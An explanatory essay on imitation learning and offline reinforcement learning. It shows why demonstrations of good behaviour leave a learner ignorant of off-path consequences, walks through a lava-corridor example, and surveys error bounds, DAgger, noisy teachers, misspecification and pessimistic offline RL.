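# Why training only on curated good behaviour can leave models ignorant of off-path consequences

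## What does a record of good behaviour leave out?

Imitation learning methods train a machine to do a task by giving it examples of someone doing the task well. A person steers a robot arm with a joystick, drives a car, or writes sample answers to customers' questions, and software records each situation and how the person responded. A learning algorithm then fits a model to the record, so that the model acts as the person did. The approach is popular because it needs no formula for success and no risky trial and error. But people who are good at a task rarely get into trouble, so their records contain very little trouble and hardly anything about the actions they knew to avoid.

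Suppose a walker is in a corridor two lanes wide and ten tiles long, with a door at the far end. The left lane is stone and the right lane is lava. The walker can move forward one tile, make a quarter turn left or make a quarter turn right. A *state* is everything that matters about the situation at one moment, here the walker's tile and facing direction. An *action* is one of the three moves. A *transition* is the change that follows an action, and the function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A trained model that acts is a policy.

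The expert's policy in this corridor is to start on the first stone tile, facing the door, and go forward until it is through. A recording of one such walk is a *demonstration*, which the textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes as the sequence of states the expert visits and actions it takes in a single episode. The states the expert visits and the actions it takes are *on-path*. All others are *off-path*: the lava tiles, both turns, and the stone tiles with the walker facing any way except towards the door.

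*Behaviour cloning* trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each demonstrated state by minimising the average of −log π(a | s) over the record, where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action a in state s. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) of a language model, which is further training on chosen example responses, applies the same procedure to text. In the corridor, training succeeds at once because the expert's action is "forward" in every recorded state. But if something turns the trained walker a quarter turn to the right, "forward" is the only move that leads into the lava.

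### Two worlds, one record

Suppose that nobody has told the learner what the red tiles do. In world A they are lava, and stepping on one ends the episode. In world B they are ordinary floor that somebody painted red. The expert has the same habit in both worlds and keeps to the stone. The learner cannot work out from the expert's walks which world it is in, and the argument for this is short:

1. The probability of any particular demonstration is a product, ρ(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · T(s₀, a₀, s₁) · π(a₁ | s₁) · T(s₁, a₁, s₂) and so on, where ρ is the distribution of starting states and π is now the expert's policy.
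2. The two worlds differ only in the T factors for stepping onto a red tile and for whatever happens after that.
3. The expert never makes such a step, so every demonstration that would contain one of those factors has probability zero.
4. All possible demonstrations therefore have the same probability in world A as in world B. A learning algorithm is a rule that turns data into a model. Given the same data it returns the same model, with the same prediction about red tiles, and that prediction is wrong in at least one of the worlds.

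A bigger network would not help, and neither would a million more walks, because each would repeat a walk the learner already has.

*OPENWAM* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for robot models that predict video and actions together, notes that successful demonstrations show only the outcomes of actions the demonstrator chose. It cites *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) for the proof, which uses a single state with two actions and a demonstrator who always picks the first. The first action has the same outcome in two possible worlds but the second does not, so the demonstrator's records are identical in both worlds.

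Yu also puts a price on the ignorance. Translated to the corridor, suppose that crossing the red tiles is a shortcut, and compress the walk into one choice between two routes with these payoffs:

| | Keep to the stone | Cross the red tiles |
|---|---|---|
| World A (lava) | 1/2 | 0 |
| World B (painted floor) | 1/2 | 1 |

A learner that crosses with probability p falls short of the best choice by p/2 in world A and by (1 − p)/2 in world B. The larger shortfall is at least 1/4 for any p. The cloned policy always keeps to the stone, so its shortfall is zero in world A and 1/2 in world B. One trial crossing reveals which world it is, and the shortfall after that is zero in both.

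At worst, the cloned policy misses a shortcut. If the red tiles are lava, it is already the best policy available. The theorem therefore gives little cause for alarm to anyone who thinks experts mostly avoid things for good reason. The calculation also leaves out the harm that a trial crossing would do in world A.

A record can include every action and still not show what each action does. Suppose the expert carries a thermometer that the recording omits, and crosses the red tiles only when they are cool, which is half the days. Every recorded crossing ends well, so the record fits a world where crossing is always safe and a world where crossing on a hot day is fatal equally well. Yu's second construction has this form. An unrecorded coin toss determines the demonstrator's choice, and someone who takes the same action without seeing the coin always gets the good outcome in one world but gets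 it only half the time in the other. A record therefore shows an action's effect only if the action occurs in it and no hidden factor influenced both the choice and the result.

Having the model predict the future before acting, as many recent robot models do, doesn't help either. If such a model learns only from demonstrations, it predicts the future that follows from the expert's behaviour. Yu proves that, with unlimited data and perfect training, such a model ends up with the same action probabilities as plain behaviour cloning. Handling the corridor requires a *world model* in a stricter sense, one that predicts what follows from any action we specify.

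### What breaks the tie

The expert's avoidance of the red tiles over ten thousand walks is a clue only to someone who assumes that a person free to use both lanes would sometimes use both. That assumption does not come from the record, and it may be false, since people also keep to one side of a corridor out of habit.

When a record doesn't show what an action leads to, the learner needs another source, such as prior knowledge. An English speaker, for example, knows most of what matters about lava from the word alone. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) uses such knowledge systematically. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a model of a world in which the actor sees only part of the state. The paper's system, Pinductor, has a language model write such a model as a computer program, checks the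 program against a handful of recorded episodes, and sends it back for repair where its predictions fail. One test world is a grid with a wall of lava and a single gap. The paper points out that a record of successes alone may never contain a step into the lava, so the learner would have to infer the result from a description or from what it already knows.

An earlier system had used only an expert's successful episodes. Six and colleagues added failures and episodes that ran out of time, and report that this improved performance in some environments. Performance still depended heavily on the written description of the environment. In the lava world, Pinductor's average reward was 0.59 with a full description and zero with none, though the zero comes from only nine episodes, and the description revealed the layout of the grid as well as the presence of lava.

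A second way to fill gaps in the record is to make assumptions about structure. A learner that assumes all tiles of one colour behave alike needs to see only one red tile in use. But such assumptions are guesses, and one of them goes wrong in Block, another test world from the same paper. In Block, a gripper moves along a row of three columns and restacks numbered blocks. The demonstrations are 15 episodes from an optimal solver, all successful, with 780 steps in total. The solver never pushes the gripper against the end of the row, so the record is equally consistent with the gripper stopping at the edge or wrapping around to the other side.

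By the end of their training on the demonstrations, eight of ten runs had the correct rule, stopping at edges, and the other two had settled on wrapping. Six and colleagues do not call the eight runs' result learning, because the language model may simply favour edges that block.

The third remedy is to add data in which somebody tries the missing action. This is the most dependable of the three, but it doesn't always work. Pinductor then practised in Block for three episodes, and the two runs with the wrong rule kept it throughout. Three runs that started with the right rule acquired the wrong one during practice, and only one of them returned to the right rule.

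### Three kinds of ignorance

When the walker is on a stone tile facing the lava, a model trained on the expert's walks might lack at least three pieces of information, each of which comes from different data.

A walker that has left the path might not know that it should turn left. It can learn this from an example of an expert acting in the same position, or from a *recovery trajectory*, a training example that starts after a mistake and contains the repair. Neither contains any information about lava. A walker trained on such examples turns back to the door without predicting what would have happened otherwise, which is good enough for getting to the door.

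A model trained only on good behaviour might not know the consequences of actions that its training record leaves out. To learn them, it needs a record of those actions and their results. The actions require no skill and need not succeed, so random ones will do. For the game Minesweeper, Six and colleagues used random clicks as demonstrations, and these readily hit mines. Such a record does not show which action is right, so the model has to work that out by combining the predicted consequences with a goal.

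The model might also be unable to tell whether going forward is impossible or merely unwise. An expert who never enters a red tile leaves the same record whether the tile is lava or a wall. This is strictly a special case of not knowing what an action causes, but a list of permitted moves can settle it without anyone trying the action. Trying the action may not settle it if the record omits the penalty. Six and colleagues gave a language model the sequences of actions and observations from their episodes, with the rewards and end-of-episode signals removed. In the lava world, the model worked out the layout of the observations correctly every time but never identified the lava as a hazard.

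A program that treats an unwise action as impossible does not always score worse for it. Six and colleagues compared the ten finished programs for the lava world with the real rules and found that five were wrong in the same way. These five treated lava as impossible to enter, when in fact entering it ends the episode. They scored 0.457 on average, against 0.514 for the five correct programs, but one of them scored higher than three of the correct ones.

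Suppose a reward of 1 at the goal is multiplied by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for each step of delay. The right move is then worth γ^d, where d depends on the distance to the goal. Stepping into lava is actually worth 0. The mistaken program treats lava as a barrier, so stepping into it only wastes a step and is worth at most γ^(d+1). Both values are less than γ^d, so a planner picks the right move with either program.

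In Block, episodes that ran on a program with the wrap-around rule earned exactly zero on average, while episodes with a correct program earned 0.257, about the same as planning with the true rules earned on the same instances. Under the wrong rule, one move off the left end appears to achieve what really takes two moves to the right, so the planner prefers it, and the gripper pushes against the edge and stays where it is. In those episodes 38% of actions changed nothing, compared with 6% in the others. Six and colleagues conclude that an error about an untried action does no harm as long as the action still looks worse than the right one, but causes failure once it looks best.

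None of this applies to a model that correctly predicts the lava's effect and steps into it anyway. The fault there is in the model's goals, and more data about lava will not fix it.

### Beliefs that nobody tests

Economists ran into the same difficulty in game theory, with people instead of algorithms. Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, describe a situation where each player responds as well as possible to their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in play. But the beliefs can be false about moves that nobody makes, and no player will see anything to contradict them, even if the game repeats forever.

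Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, call such false beliefs superstitions and give a numerical example. Two countries can each offer foreign investors either a monopoly or open competition. A unit of investment is worth 1 to the country and 2 to investors under monopoly, and 3 to the country and 1 to investors under competition, so competition is better overall. An international agency that wants to maximise the total has both countries grant monopolies. One time in ten, a single government refuses, and investors move everything to the other country.

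The agency's statisticians find that refusing a monopoly is associated with a welfare of zero, while granting one is associated with an average of 3.3, so they recommend monopolies. If both countries had refused, the investor would have stayed and welfare would have been 4 in each. The record does contain refusals, but not the joint refusal that would have corrected the mistake.

A superstition can last if it makes a good policy look bad, because nobody adopts the policy and no correcting evidence arrives. If it makes a bad policy look good, somebody adopts the policy, it fails, and people learn. Similarly, a walker who mistakes floor for lava never steps on it and never finds out, while one who mistakes lava for floor finds out at the first step, though too late. Fudenberg and Levine's remedies are much the same as those for the corridor. Players can experiment, or the agency can use what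 it knows of the firms' profits to work out that they would go on investing.

Experiments teach little about what happens far off the path, though. Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *Superstition and Rational Learning*, argue that false beliefs two or more steps off the path are more likely to last than those only one step off it. Their example is the Code of Hammurabi, which tested accusations by whether a person survived in the river. The lava in the corridor is also two steps off the path, a turn and then a step. An occasional stray turn is enough to learn about turning, but not about the lava. Players in a game can at least choose to experiment, whereas a model that trains on a finished record cannot.

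### Why the gap might not matter

One could object that a walker who never leaves the stone doesn't need to know about lava. The expert may not know what the red tiles do either, but still reaches the door every time.

Yu's own results support the reply. If a cloned policy matches the expert's action probabilities exactly, and the expert used no information missing from the record, then the policy produces whole journeys with the same probabilities as the expert. No score or safety statistic computed from those journeys can distinguish the two. If the expert never touches the lava, neither does the copy, and the copy's ignorance is as harmless as the expert's. The proof requires an exact copy, however. An inexact one will eventually make a turn that the expert never made. This starts compounding error, in which a small mistake leads to an unfamiliar state where further mistakes are more likely.

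## What happens when an imitator leaves the demonstrated path?

An inexact clone of the expert eventually leaves the demonstrated path. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) worked out how much it can lose in the worst case. If a task has H steps, each worth up to one point, and the clone picks the wrong action in a fraction e of the situations the expert gets into, it can fall short of the expert by about e × H² points, though never by more than H.

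Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short derivation of the square:

1. The clone makes its first mistake at step t if it is right t − 1 times and then wrong, which has probability e(1 − e)^(t−1).
2. Nothing in its training covers what comes next, so assume that it earns nothing from then on. It loses H − t + 1 points.
3. Multiply the two and add up over all t. The total is at most e × (H + (H − 1) + … + 1), or eH(H + 1)/2, which grows as eH².

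With e = 0.001 and H = 100, the sum is 4.9 points out of 100. The theorem allows a loss of up to 10 because e is an average over the whole journey, and mistakes may be unevenly spread. A clone that errs on the first step in 10% of journeys and never on later steps still has an average error rate of 0.001, but it loses everything in one journey out of ten. If a mistake affected only the step it happened on, the loss would be 0.1. Doubling the journey to 200 steps would double that loss to 0.2 but quadruple the theorem's worst case to 40.

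The training score gives no warning of this, since it covers only the expert's own states.

### Asking the expert about the learner's own states

The H² bound covers the worst case, in which every mistake does as much damage as possible. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) define u as the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. This number is small on a wide road but can be as large as H on a cliff edge. They prove that the loss is at most u × e × H.

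The proof swaps the expert for the learner one step at a time. If the learner acts for t + 1 steps instead of t before the expert takes over, only one action can change, and it changes only if the learner disagrees with the expert there. The difference in reward is therefore at most u times the chance of a disagreement. H such swaps turn a journey made entirely by the expert into one made entirely by the learner, so the total difference is at most ueH. With u = 5 and the numbers above, that is half a point instead of 10.

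There is a catch, which is that e now means the error rate in the states that the *learner* reaches. A policy can be right 99.9% of the time on the expert's states and hopeless on its own. Bringing down the new e takes *on-policy data*, which is data gathered in states that the model being trained reaches by its own actions. Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects such data as follows:

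1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the states it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on everything.
5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the policy that does best in validation.

The expert can also take some of the actions in the early rounds. Otherwise a poor first policy may fill the dataset with states that better policies never visit.

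Ross and colleagues tried this on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. Adding more laps by the human expert did not improve cloning, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 data points each. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The clone often got stuck against an obstacle, because no demonstration began from that position. DAgger added such positions to the data, and Mario learned to get out of them.

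The gain was much smaller in handwriting recognition, where accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.5%. In that task, the learner's behaviour affects its next input only through its prediction of the previous letter, so an error changes that input little.

DAgger stores pairs of a state and the expert's action in it. The run also shows what the learner's own action led to, but the algorithm doesn't train on that. Mario can therefore learn to jump when stuck without learning to predict anything. Researchers still build on the idea. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* adapts it to feedback such as execution traces and corrections. In Scale AI's *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, an expert model takes over from a software agent partway through a task.

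### How far can N demonstrations go?

Ross and Bagnell take the error rate as given, whereas Rajaraman and colleagues fix the amount of data, with N demonstrations in a world of |S| states, and ask how well any method could do. Cloning a *deterministic* expert, one that always takes the same action in the same situation, loses at most about |S|H²/N. No method can guarantee a smaller loss in every world, even one that acts for N episodes and asks the expert what to do at every step, so DAgger has no advantage over cloning in the worst case.

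In a state that never came up in the demonstrations, the learner has no data on what the expert would do or where any action leads, so it has to guess. In worst-case environments, a wrong guess can ruin the rest of the episode. This is consistent with the ueH bound, because u is about H in such environments.

Rajaraman and colleagues also point out that cloning needs only a single demonstration to lose nothing on the example Ross and Bagnell used to show quadratic loss. The example is about a policy that errs at a fixed rate, and a policy that learns from data need not err at that rate.

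A learner that knows the transition function can get past the barrier. Rajaraman and colleagues' algorithm, Mimic-MD, copies the expert wherever the record contains an action. Elsewhere it chooses actions so that the states it will visit match those in the record as closely as possible, which requires working out where actions lead. Its loss is at most about |S|H^(3/2)/N. For 1,000 states, 100 steps and a million demonstrations, the two formulas give 10 points and 1 point, ignoring constant factors. Both learners have the same demonstrations and no further help from the expert, so the whole difference comes from knowing what actions do.

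### Guarantees that do not grow with the journey

For over a decade, researchers usually took these results to mean that cloning is a poor choice for long tasks, and that online methods, which can keep acting and asking the expert, are better than offline methods, which have only recorded demonstrations. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, dispute this for cloning that minimises the logarithmic loss, which is the average of −log π(a | s).

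The argument starts from the product formula for the probability of a demonstration. The transition factors in it are the same for every candidate policy, so the policy with the lowest log loss is also the one that makes the recorded journeys, taken whole, most probable. This is maximum likelihood estimation, and classical statistics limits how far such an estimate can be from the truth. The measure of distance is the squared Hellinger distance,

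D² = ½ Σ (√P(τ) − √Q(τ))²,

where the sum runs over all possible journeys τ, and P and Q are their probabilities under the expert and the clone. It is 0 if the two behave identically and 1 if they have no journey in common.

Suppose the learner chooses from a finite class Π of policies that includes the expert's. After n demonstrations, D² is at most about log(|Π|/δ)/n, with probability 1 − δ. The number of steps in the task does not appear in this bound. For a deterministic expert, D² equals, to within a factor of two, the probability that the learner ever departs from the expert's actions. A departure reduces the total reward by at most R, the range of the total reward, so the expected loss of reward is at most about R × log(|Π|/δ)/n.

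With a million candidate policies and δ = 1%, the logarithm is 18.4. Ignoring constants, about 1,840 demonstrations bring the loss down to 0.01R, whether each demonstration has ten steps or ten thousand. If the only reward is a point for a correct final answer, as with a maths problem, R is 1 and length makes no difference.

The new formula also gives a loss of 10 points out of 100 for a clone with e = 0.001. Such a clone departs from the expert on about one 100-step journey in ten, and R is 100 when each step is worth a point. The two theories agree about any particular clone but differ on whether e stays the same as journeys get longer. Under Foster and colleagues' assumptions, e has to fall, because a longer demonstration contains more examples of the same rule.

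The guarantee depends heavily on those assumptions. R grows with H if rewards arrive at every step, and log |Π| grows with H if the policy needs separate parameters for every step. When both are true in a world of |S| states, the formula gives the |S|H²/N of Rajaraman and colleagues, apart from a factor for the number of actions. If the expert's choices are partly random, the guarantee weakens to about R × √(log(|Π|/δ)/n), so 1,840 demonstrations leave a loss of 0.1R instead of 0.01R.

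Where the assumptions hold, Foster and colleagues show that online imitation cannot improve on cloning in the worst case. This seems right, but it depends partly on treating a round of questions along a whole journey as equal to one demonstration. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) counts labelled states instead, so a learner can request one label at a time. By that measure, its interactive algorithm, Stagger, needs significantly less labelling than cloning, as long as the expert can recover from mistakes with little loss.

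The guarantee also doesn't cover what the clone does after a departure. It limits how often departures happen and counts the full R for each, so a clone that always finds its way back gets the same bound as one that always walks into the lava.

### Teachers who slip

Real demonstrators make mistakes. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models a demonstrator who at each step follows a good policy with probability 1 − η and otherwise picks an action at random from a noise distribution. The number of recordings a learner needs to match the good policy can grow by a factor of about (1 − η)^−(H+2), where H is the number of steps, even if the learner knows η and the noise distribution exactly. No offline method avoids this in the worst case. Over 100 steps, the factor is 2.8 when η is 1% and about 46,000 when η is 10%.

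At a slip rate of 10% per step, only about one 100-step recording in 38,000 has no slips. After a slip, the recording may continue in places the good policy would never go, so the data contain plenty of off-path material but hardly any of the later stretches of the good path. This is the opposite of the corridor example, where the data contained nothing off the path.

An online learner can follow the good path itself and query the teacher along the way. If the good policy is deterministic, each answer is right with probability at least 1 − η, regardless of how many steps came before, and enough answers reveal the right action. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the number of rounds needed grows at most as H² when the learner knows the noise. If the good policy is deterministic and the noise is neither too frequent nor too concentrated on one action, the number of rounds need not grow with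 H at all, and the learner doesn't have to know the noise.

Sriraman and colleagues aim to explain the success of *on-policy distillation*, in which a student language model writes text and a teacher model provides probabilities for each next token. In one experiment, small language models learned to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out the intermediate results. With an uncorrupted teacher, most methods worked, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) learned fastest. The researchers then corrupted each of the teacher's tokens with probability 0.2 and, after the first error, corrupted every token. SFT and standard on-policy distillation learned nothing, even after more than a million interactions with the teacher, while the paper's own variant, NAIL, reached perfect accuracy.

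The main difference is that NAIL has the student always write its most probable token, whereas the standard method samples and so strays more often. Once the text contains an error, this teacher's output is only noise. The student does better because it stays on the right path long enough to get useful output from the teacher. Practice at recovery probably has little to do with the benefit of interaction here.

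In a second experiment, on school maths problems, a student model with 270 million parameters learned from a teacher with a billion. All the online methods beat SFT by a wide margin even with a clean teacher, which the theory of noisy teachers does not predict. A likely reason is that the student is too small to copy the teacher.

### Learners that cannot copy the expert

Foster and colleagues' guarantee applies only when the expert's policy is in the learner's class. Otherwise the class is *misspecified*, which is common in robotics because a robot rarely has the same limbs and senses as the person demonstrating. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, observe that such a learner will inevitably make some mistakes and should choose the ones that hurt its performance least. The demonstrations don't show which mistakes those are, because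 the expert made none of them.

One way to work out what happens off the demonstrated path is to use known dynamics. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe STILE, a method that uses known transitions to compare every pair of candidate policies and picks one whose states and actions best match the expert's. With a modest number of demonstrations, the chosen policy has little loss beyond what no candidate could avoid. But neural networks would require far too many comparisons, so the method is mainly of theoretical interest.

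The practical way for an imitator to learn what to do off the path is trial and error, and the results depend on where the trials begin. A common shortcut is to start the learner in states taken from the demonstrations. A humanoid robot might then learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point without being able to reach that point, which makes the practice useless. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues prove that it helps to add starting states from other sources, such as clumsier demonstrations, provided that these cover the states the learner's best achievable policy would visit. The concentrability coefficient, a ratio of visit frequencies, can measure this coverage. Because coverage matters, data from a worse performer can be more useful than data from a better one.

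Some of what a small learner fails to copy may not matter. An expert with two equally good routes may choose between them by some elaborate rule, and a clone has to learn that rule to match it. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) require the learner to represent only the expert's *value function*, which is the total reward to expect after taking a given action in a given state and then letting the expert carry on. Their algorithm, OVI, queries the expert for actions in states the learner visits and uses them to find a suitable value function. In tests on four standard control tasks, the expert network had 64 units per layer. Cloning and DAgger did well when the learner was equally wide and got worse as it shrank, while OVI still performed well with two units per layer.

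This approach fails without interaction. Viano and colleagues construct tasks with just two steps, in which the learner knows that the true value function is one of two candidates. A learner that has only demonstrations still needs a number of them proportional to the number of states. OVI needs only one answer from the expert, in a state that the demonstrations don't reach.

In another of their constructions, the learner has the exact reward function and can interact with the environment, but it still needs a number of rounds proportional to the number of states. This is because it doesn't know which actions lead to the rewarded states.

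### When actions are continuous

The bounds on cloning so far treat each action as either right or wrong. This suits words and chess moves but not steering angles, because a clone that turns the wheel by 10.01 degrees is counted as wrong if the expert turns it by 10. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that a learner can estimate a smooth function from n examples to within about 1/n and still never match it exactly. The error rate e is then 1 and the Hellinger distance is at its maximum, so neither Ross and Bagnell's bound nor Foster and colleagues' is useful.

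Small errors can grow much faster than H². Simchowitz and colleagues consider strongly stable systems, where the effects of any nudge die away exponentially, and experts that are smooth and deterministic. They prove that for some of these systems, if a learner produces a similarly smooth and simple policy, its error when it acts will exceed its error on the expert's states by a factor that grows as 1.05^H, up to a ceiling. That factor is about 130 over 100 steps and about 17,000 over 200. The result holds for any method of learning from the demonstrations, including methods that have access to the reward.

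The proof again uses two worlds that the learner cannot tell apart. Each world has its own expert, whose corrections keep that world steady but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both worlds, but it would imitate either expert badly. Simchowitz and colleagues stress that the result depends on the learner's ignorance of the dynamics. If the learner knew which world it was in, it could restrict itself to policies that keep that world steady. In their simulation of such a system, doing nothing or feeding in random inputs ended up better than every policy learned from the expert.

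One way around the theorem is to commit to four or eight actions at a time and carry them out without checking the state in between, which reduced the drift in the simulation. Another is to collect demonstrations that are sufficiently spread out around the path. Even plain cloning then avoids the problem, if the expert's corrections steady the system. This is compatible with the result on noisy teachers, because their slips put wrong actions into the record, whereas spread-out demonstrations show right actions from more places. If the system may be unstable, no offline method avoids exponential error growth in the worst case.

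### Lost reward and knowledge of consequences

These theorems all bound lost reward. They don't measure whether a policy could predict the result of an untried action, and a policy can lose no reward even if it can't make such predictions.

In the mathematical analyses, the learner may start with knowledge of its actions' consequences. This knowledge gets Mimic-MD past the H² barrier, lets STILE choose among imperfect policies, and removes the exponential growth for continuous actions. It helps in each case because the learner's copy is inexact. When the copy is nearly exact, there is hardly any loss left to reduce, so ignorance of what lies off the path does little harm.

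The clone's ignorance of off-path consequences becomes harmful when the environment changes. Suppose a fan in the corridor gives the walker a quarter turn to the right before 1% of its steps. The clone goes forward regardless, so over ten steps about 9.6% of its walks end in the lava. An expert would turn back to its original heading and lose one step. The clone's guarantee remains valid, but only for a corridor without a fan.

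A new task has a similar effect. If the walker now has to fetch a key from beyond the red tiles, the guarantee still compares it with someone who walks straight to the door.

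## What can a fixed dataset say about actions it rarely contains?

A walker that has to cope with a fan or fetch a key needs knowledge that is missing from the expert's walks but might be in records of other people's walks. *Offline reinforcement learning* (offline RL) trains a policy on a fixed set of records, with no further trials. Each record holds a state, the action taken there, the reward that followed and the next state. The actions can come from an expert, a beginner or a random number generator. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a hospital that cannot run new experiments on past patients and has to improve its treatments from existing files. The survey calls *coverage* the central challenge, because the policy that produced the data may have visited very different states and taken very different actions from the best policy.

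### Measuring coverage

Let μ(s, a) be the share of records in which action a was taken in state s, and let d(s, a) be the share of its time that a policy π would spend taking that action in that state. The *concentrability coefficient* of π is the largest value of d(s, a)/μ(s, a) over all states and actions. It is 1 if the data match π's behaviour exactly, 50 if the most under-represented part of π's behaviour is fifty times rarer in the data than under π, and infinite if π does anything that never appears in the data.

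Much of the older theory required a limit on the coefficients of all policies at once, so the data had to include even actions no sensible person would take. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, require only a finite coefficient, C\*, for one good policy.

Take a world with one state and five actions, and an expert who always picks action 1. The coefficient of a policy that always picks action a is then simply 1/μ(a):

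| Dataset | Always pick action 1 | Always pick one of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Expert only | 1 | infinite |
| 90% expert, 10% uniformly random | 1.09 | 50 |
| All uniformly random | 5 | 5 |

In the middle row, a fifth of the random actions are action 1, so its share is 0.9 + 0.02 = 0.92, and 1/0.92 is about 1.09. Each other action has a share of 0.02. Data from the expert alone are ideal for matching the expert but useless for evaluating actions the expert doesn't take. Replacing a tenth of the data with random actions makes it possible to evaluate those actions and barely affects how well the data serve for matching the expert.

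This works well for single steps but poorly for sequences. If the noise affects each step independently, three specified wrong steps in a row occur with probability 0.02³, or once in 125,000 tries. A policy that takes those three steps has a coefficient of 125,000, so this kind of noise covers only short deviations. It would be better to concentrate the same amount of noise in whole journeys, making one journey in ten random from start to finish. The three steps would then open a journey with probability 0.1 × 0.2³, or once in 1,250. But longer sequences would still be rare, since a specified run of ten wrong steps would open about one journey in a hundred million.

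Viano and colleagues prove that an offline imitator which picks actions by their estimated value can fall short of the expert even with unlimited demonstrations, unless the expert's own behaviour covers the states widely enough. When several actions have equally high values, the imitator has to choose among them at random, while the expert may use only some of them.

### Marking down what the data barely cover

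Rashidinejad and colleagues show how the obvious method, choosing the action with the highest average reward in the data, can fail. Suppose that action 1 always gives a reward of 1/2, and that each of the others gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If the data contain a single trial of action 2 and it happened to give 1, action 2 has an average of 1 and looks like the best choice. This can happen even with good data, where C\* is 1.1, and the expected loss can be close to 0.3 however large the dataset is.

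*Pessimism* is the practice of scoring poorly covered actions low instead of guessing that they are good. Rashidinejad and colleagues study a *lower confidence bound* (LCB) algorithm, which for a single state works as follows:

1. For each action a, count its trials N(a) and average its rewards.
2. Subtract a penalty of √(log(2A/δ)/(2N(a))), where A is the number of actions and δ is the accepted chance of error. An action with no trials gets an average of 0 and a penalty of 1.
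3. Pick the action with the highest result.

With 1,000 records from the middle row of the table and δ = 0.001, action 1 has about 920 trials and a penalty of 0.07, so its score is 0.43. Each other action has about 20 trials and a penalty of 0.48, so it would need an average reward above 0.91 to score higher. An action that is rewarded a quarter of the time has almost no chance of averaging that much in 20 trials.

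An action with an average reward of 0.8 would probably lose too, although it is much better than the expert's action. It needs about 40 trials to overtake action 1, which requires a dataset of about 2,000 records at this level of noise. If the data come from the expert alone, its score is −1 however large the dataset is.

For tasks with many steps, the algorithm calculates the value of each state and action from the rewards and transitions in the data, subtracting a similar penalty in each round of the calculation. Suppose there are N records and S states. Ignoring logarithms and the length of the task, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the algorithm's loss is at most about S/N when C\* is within roughly 1/N of 1, and √(SC\*/N) otherwise. Reducing the loss tenfold takes ten times as much data at the first rate and a hundred times as much at the second. With a large dataset, the slower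 rate applies even when C\* is 1.09.

A little noise can do so much harm because the learner does not know which records are the expert's. With a single state, it can identify the expert's action by counting, because action 1 appears 46 times as often as any other. With many states, the noise can be concentrated in a few of them. A C\* of 1.1 allows a dataset in which a wrong action is the most common one in about a tenth of all states. A learner that copies the most common action gets those states wrong, and Rashidinejad and colleagues show that no amount of extra data fixes this. The LCB algorithm can get those states right because it also uses the rewards.

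### When offline RL beats cloning

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, ask whether rewards help when good demonstrations are already available. They consider tasks where the total reward is at most 1, such as a single point for success. If C\* is exactly 1 and nothing more is known about the task, rewards don't help. Cloning's loss comes entirely from states missing from the data, and an offline RL method has no information about those states either.

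Offline RL can do better than behavioural cloning if the starting positions change between training and use, or if the task has few *critical* states, in which only a few actions work. A robot in a wide tunnel can take many headings and still get through, while a narrow doorway requires the right one. In the tunnel, an RL method can learn from the rewards that many headings are good enough and settle on any of them, whereas a clone has to reproduce the expert's choice. At the doorway the two methods do equally well. The corridor with lava is closer to what Kumar and colleagues call a cliff walk, where every state is critical and offline RL loses this advantage.

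The proof for critical states assumes that the data contain every action in every state some minimum number of times. Demonstrations from a deterministic expert never meet this condition. The theorem is therefore better evidence for the value of slightly noisy data than for the value of offline RL on clean demonstrations.

Kumar and colleagues also compare offline RL on noisy data with cloning an equal amount of pure expert data. If the noisy data cover the states and actions that matter to the best policy, their bound on offline RL's loss grows as √H, where H is the number of steps, while the bound for cloning grows as H. Making a task four times as long therefore doubles the offline RL bound and quadruples the cloning bound.

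In their experiments, the RL method is conservative Q-learning (CQL), a pessimistic method that lowers the estimated value of actions outside the data. These are the success rates on three simulated robot-arm tasks, where the expert is a script and the noisy data include its failed attempts:

| Task | Cloning, expert data | Untuned CQL, expert data | Tuned CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy-expert data |
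|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open and grasp | 33.2% | 22.8% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close, open and grasp | 17.4% | 20.0% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Pick, place, open and grasp | 14.5% | 12.3% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

All the datasets for a task are the same size. Changing the method raises success by 9 to 32 points, and changing the data adds another 40 to 62, so on these tasks including failures in the data helped more than changing the algorithm.

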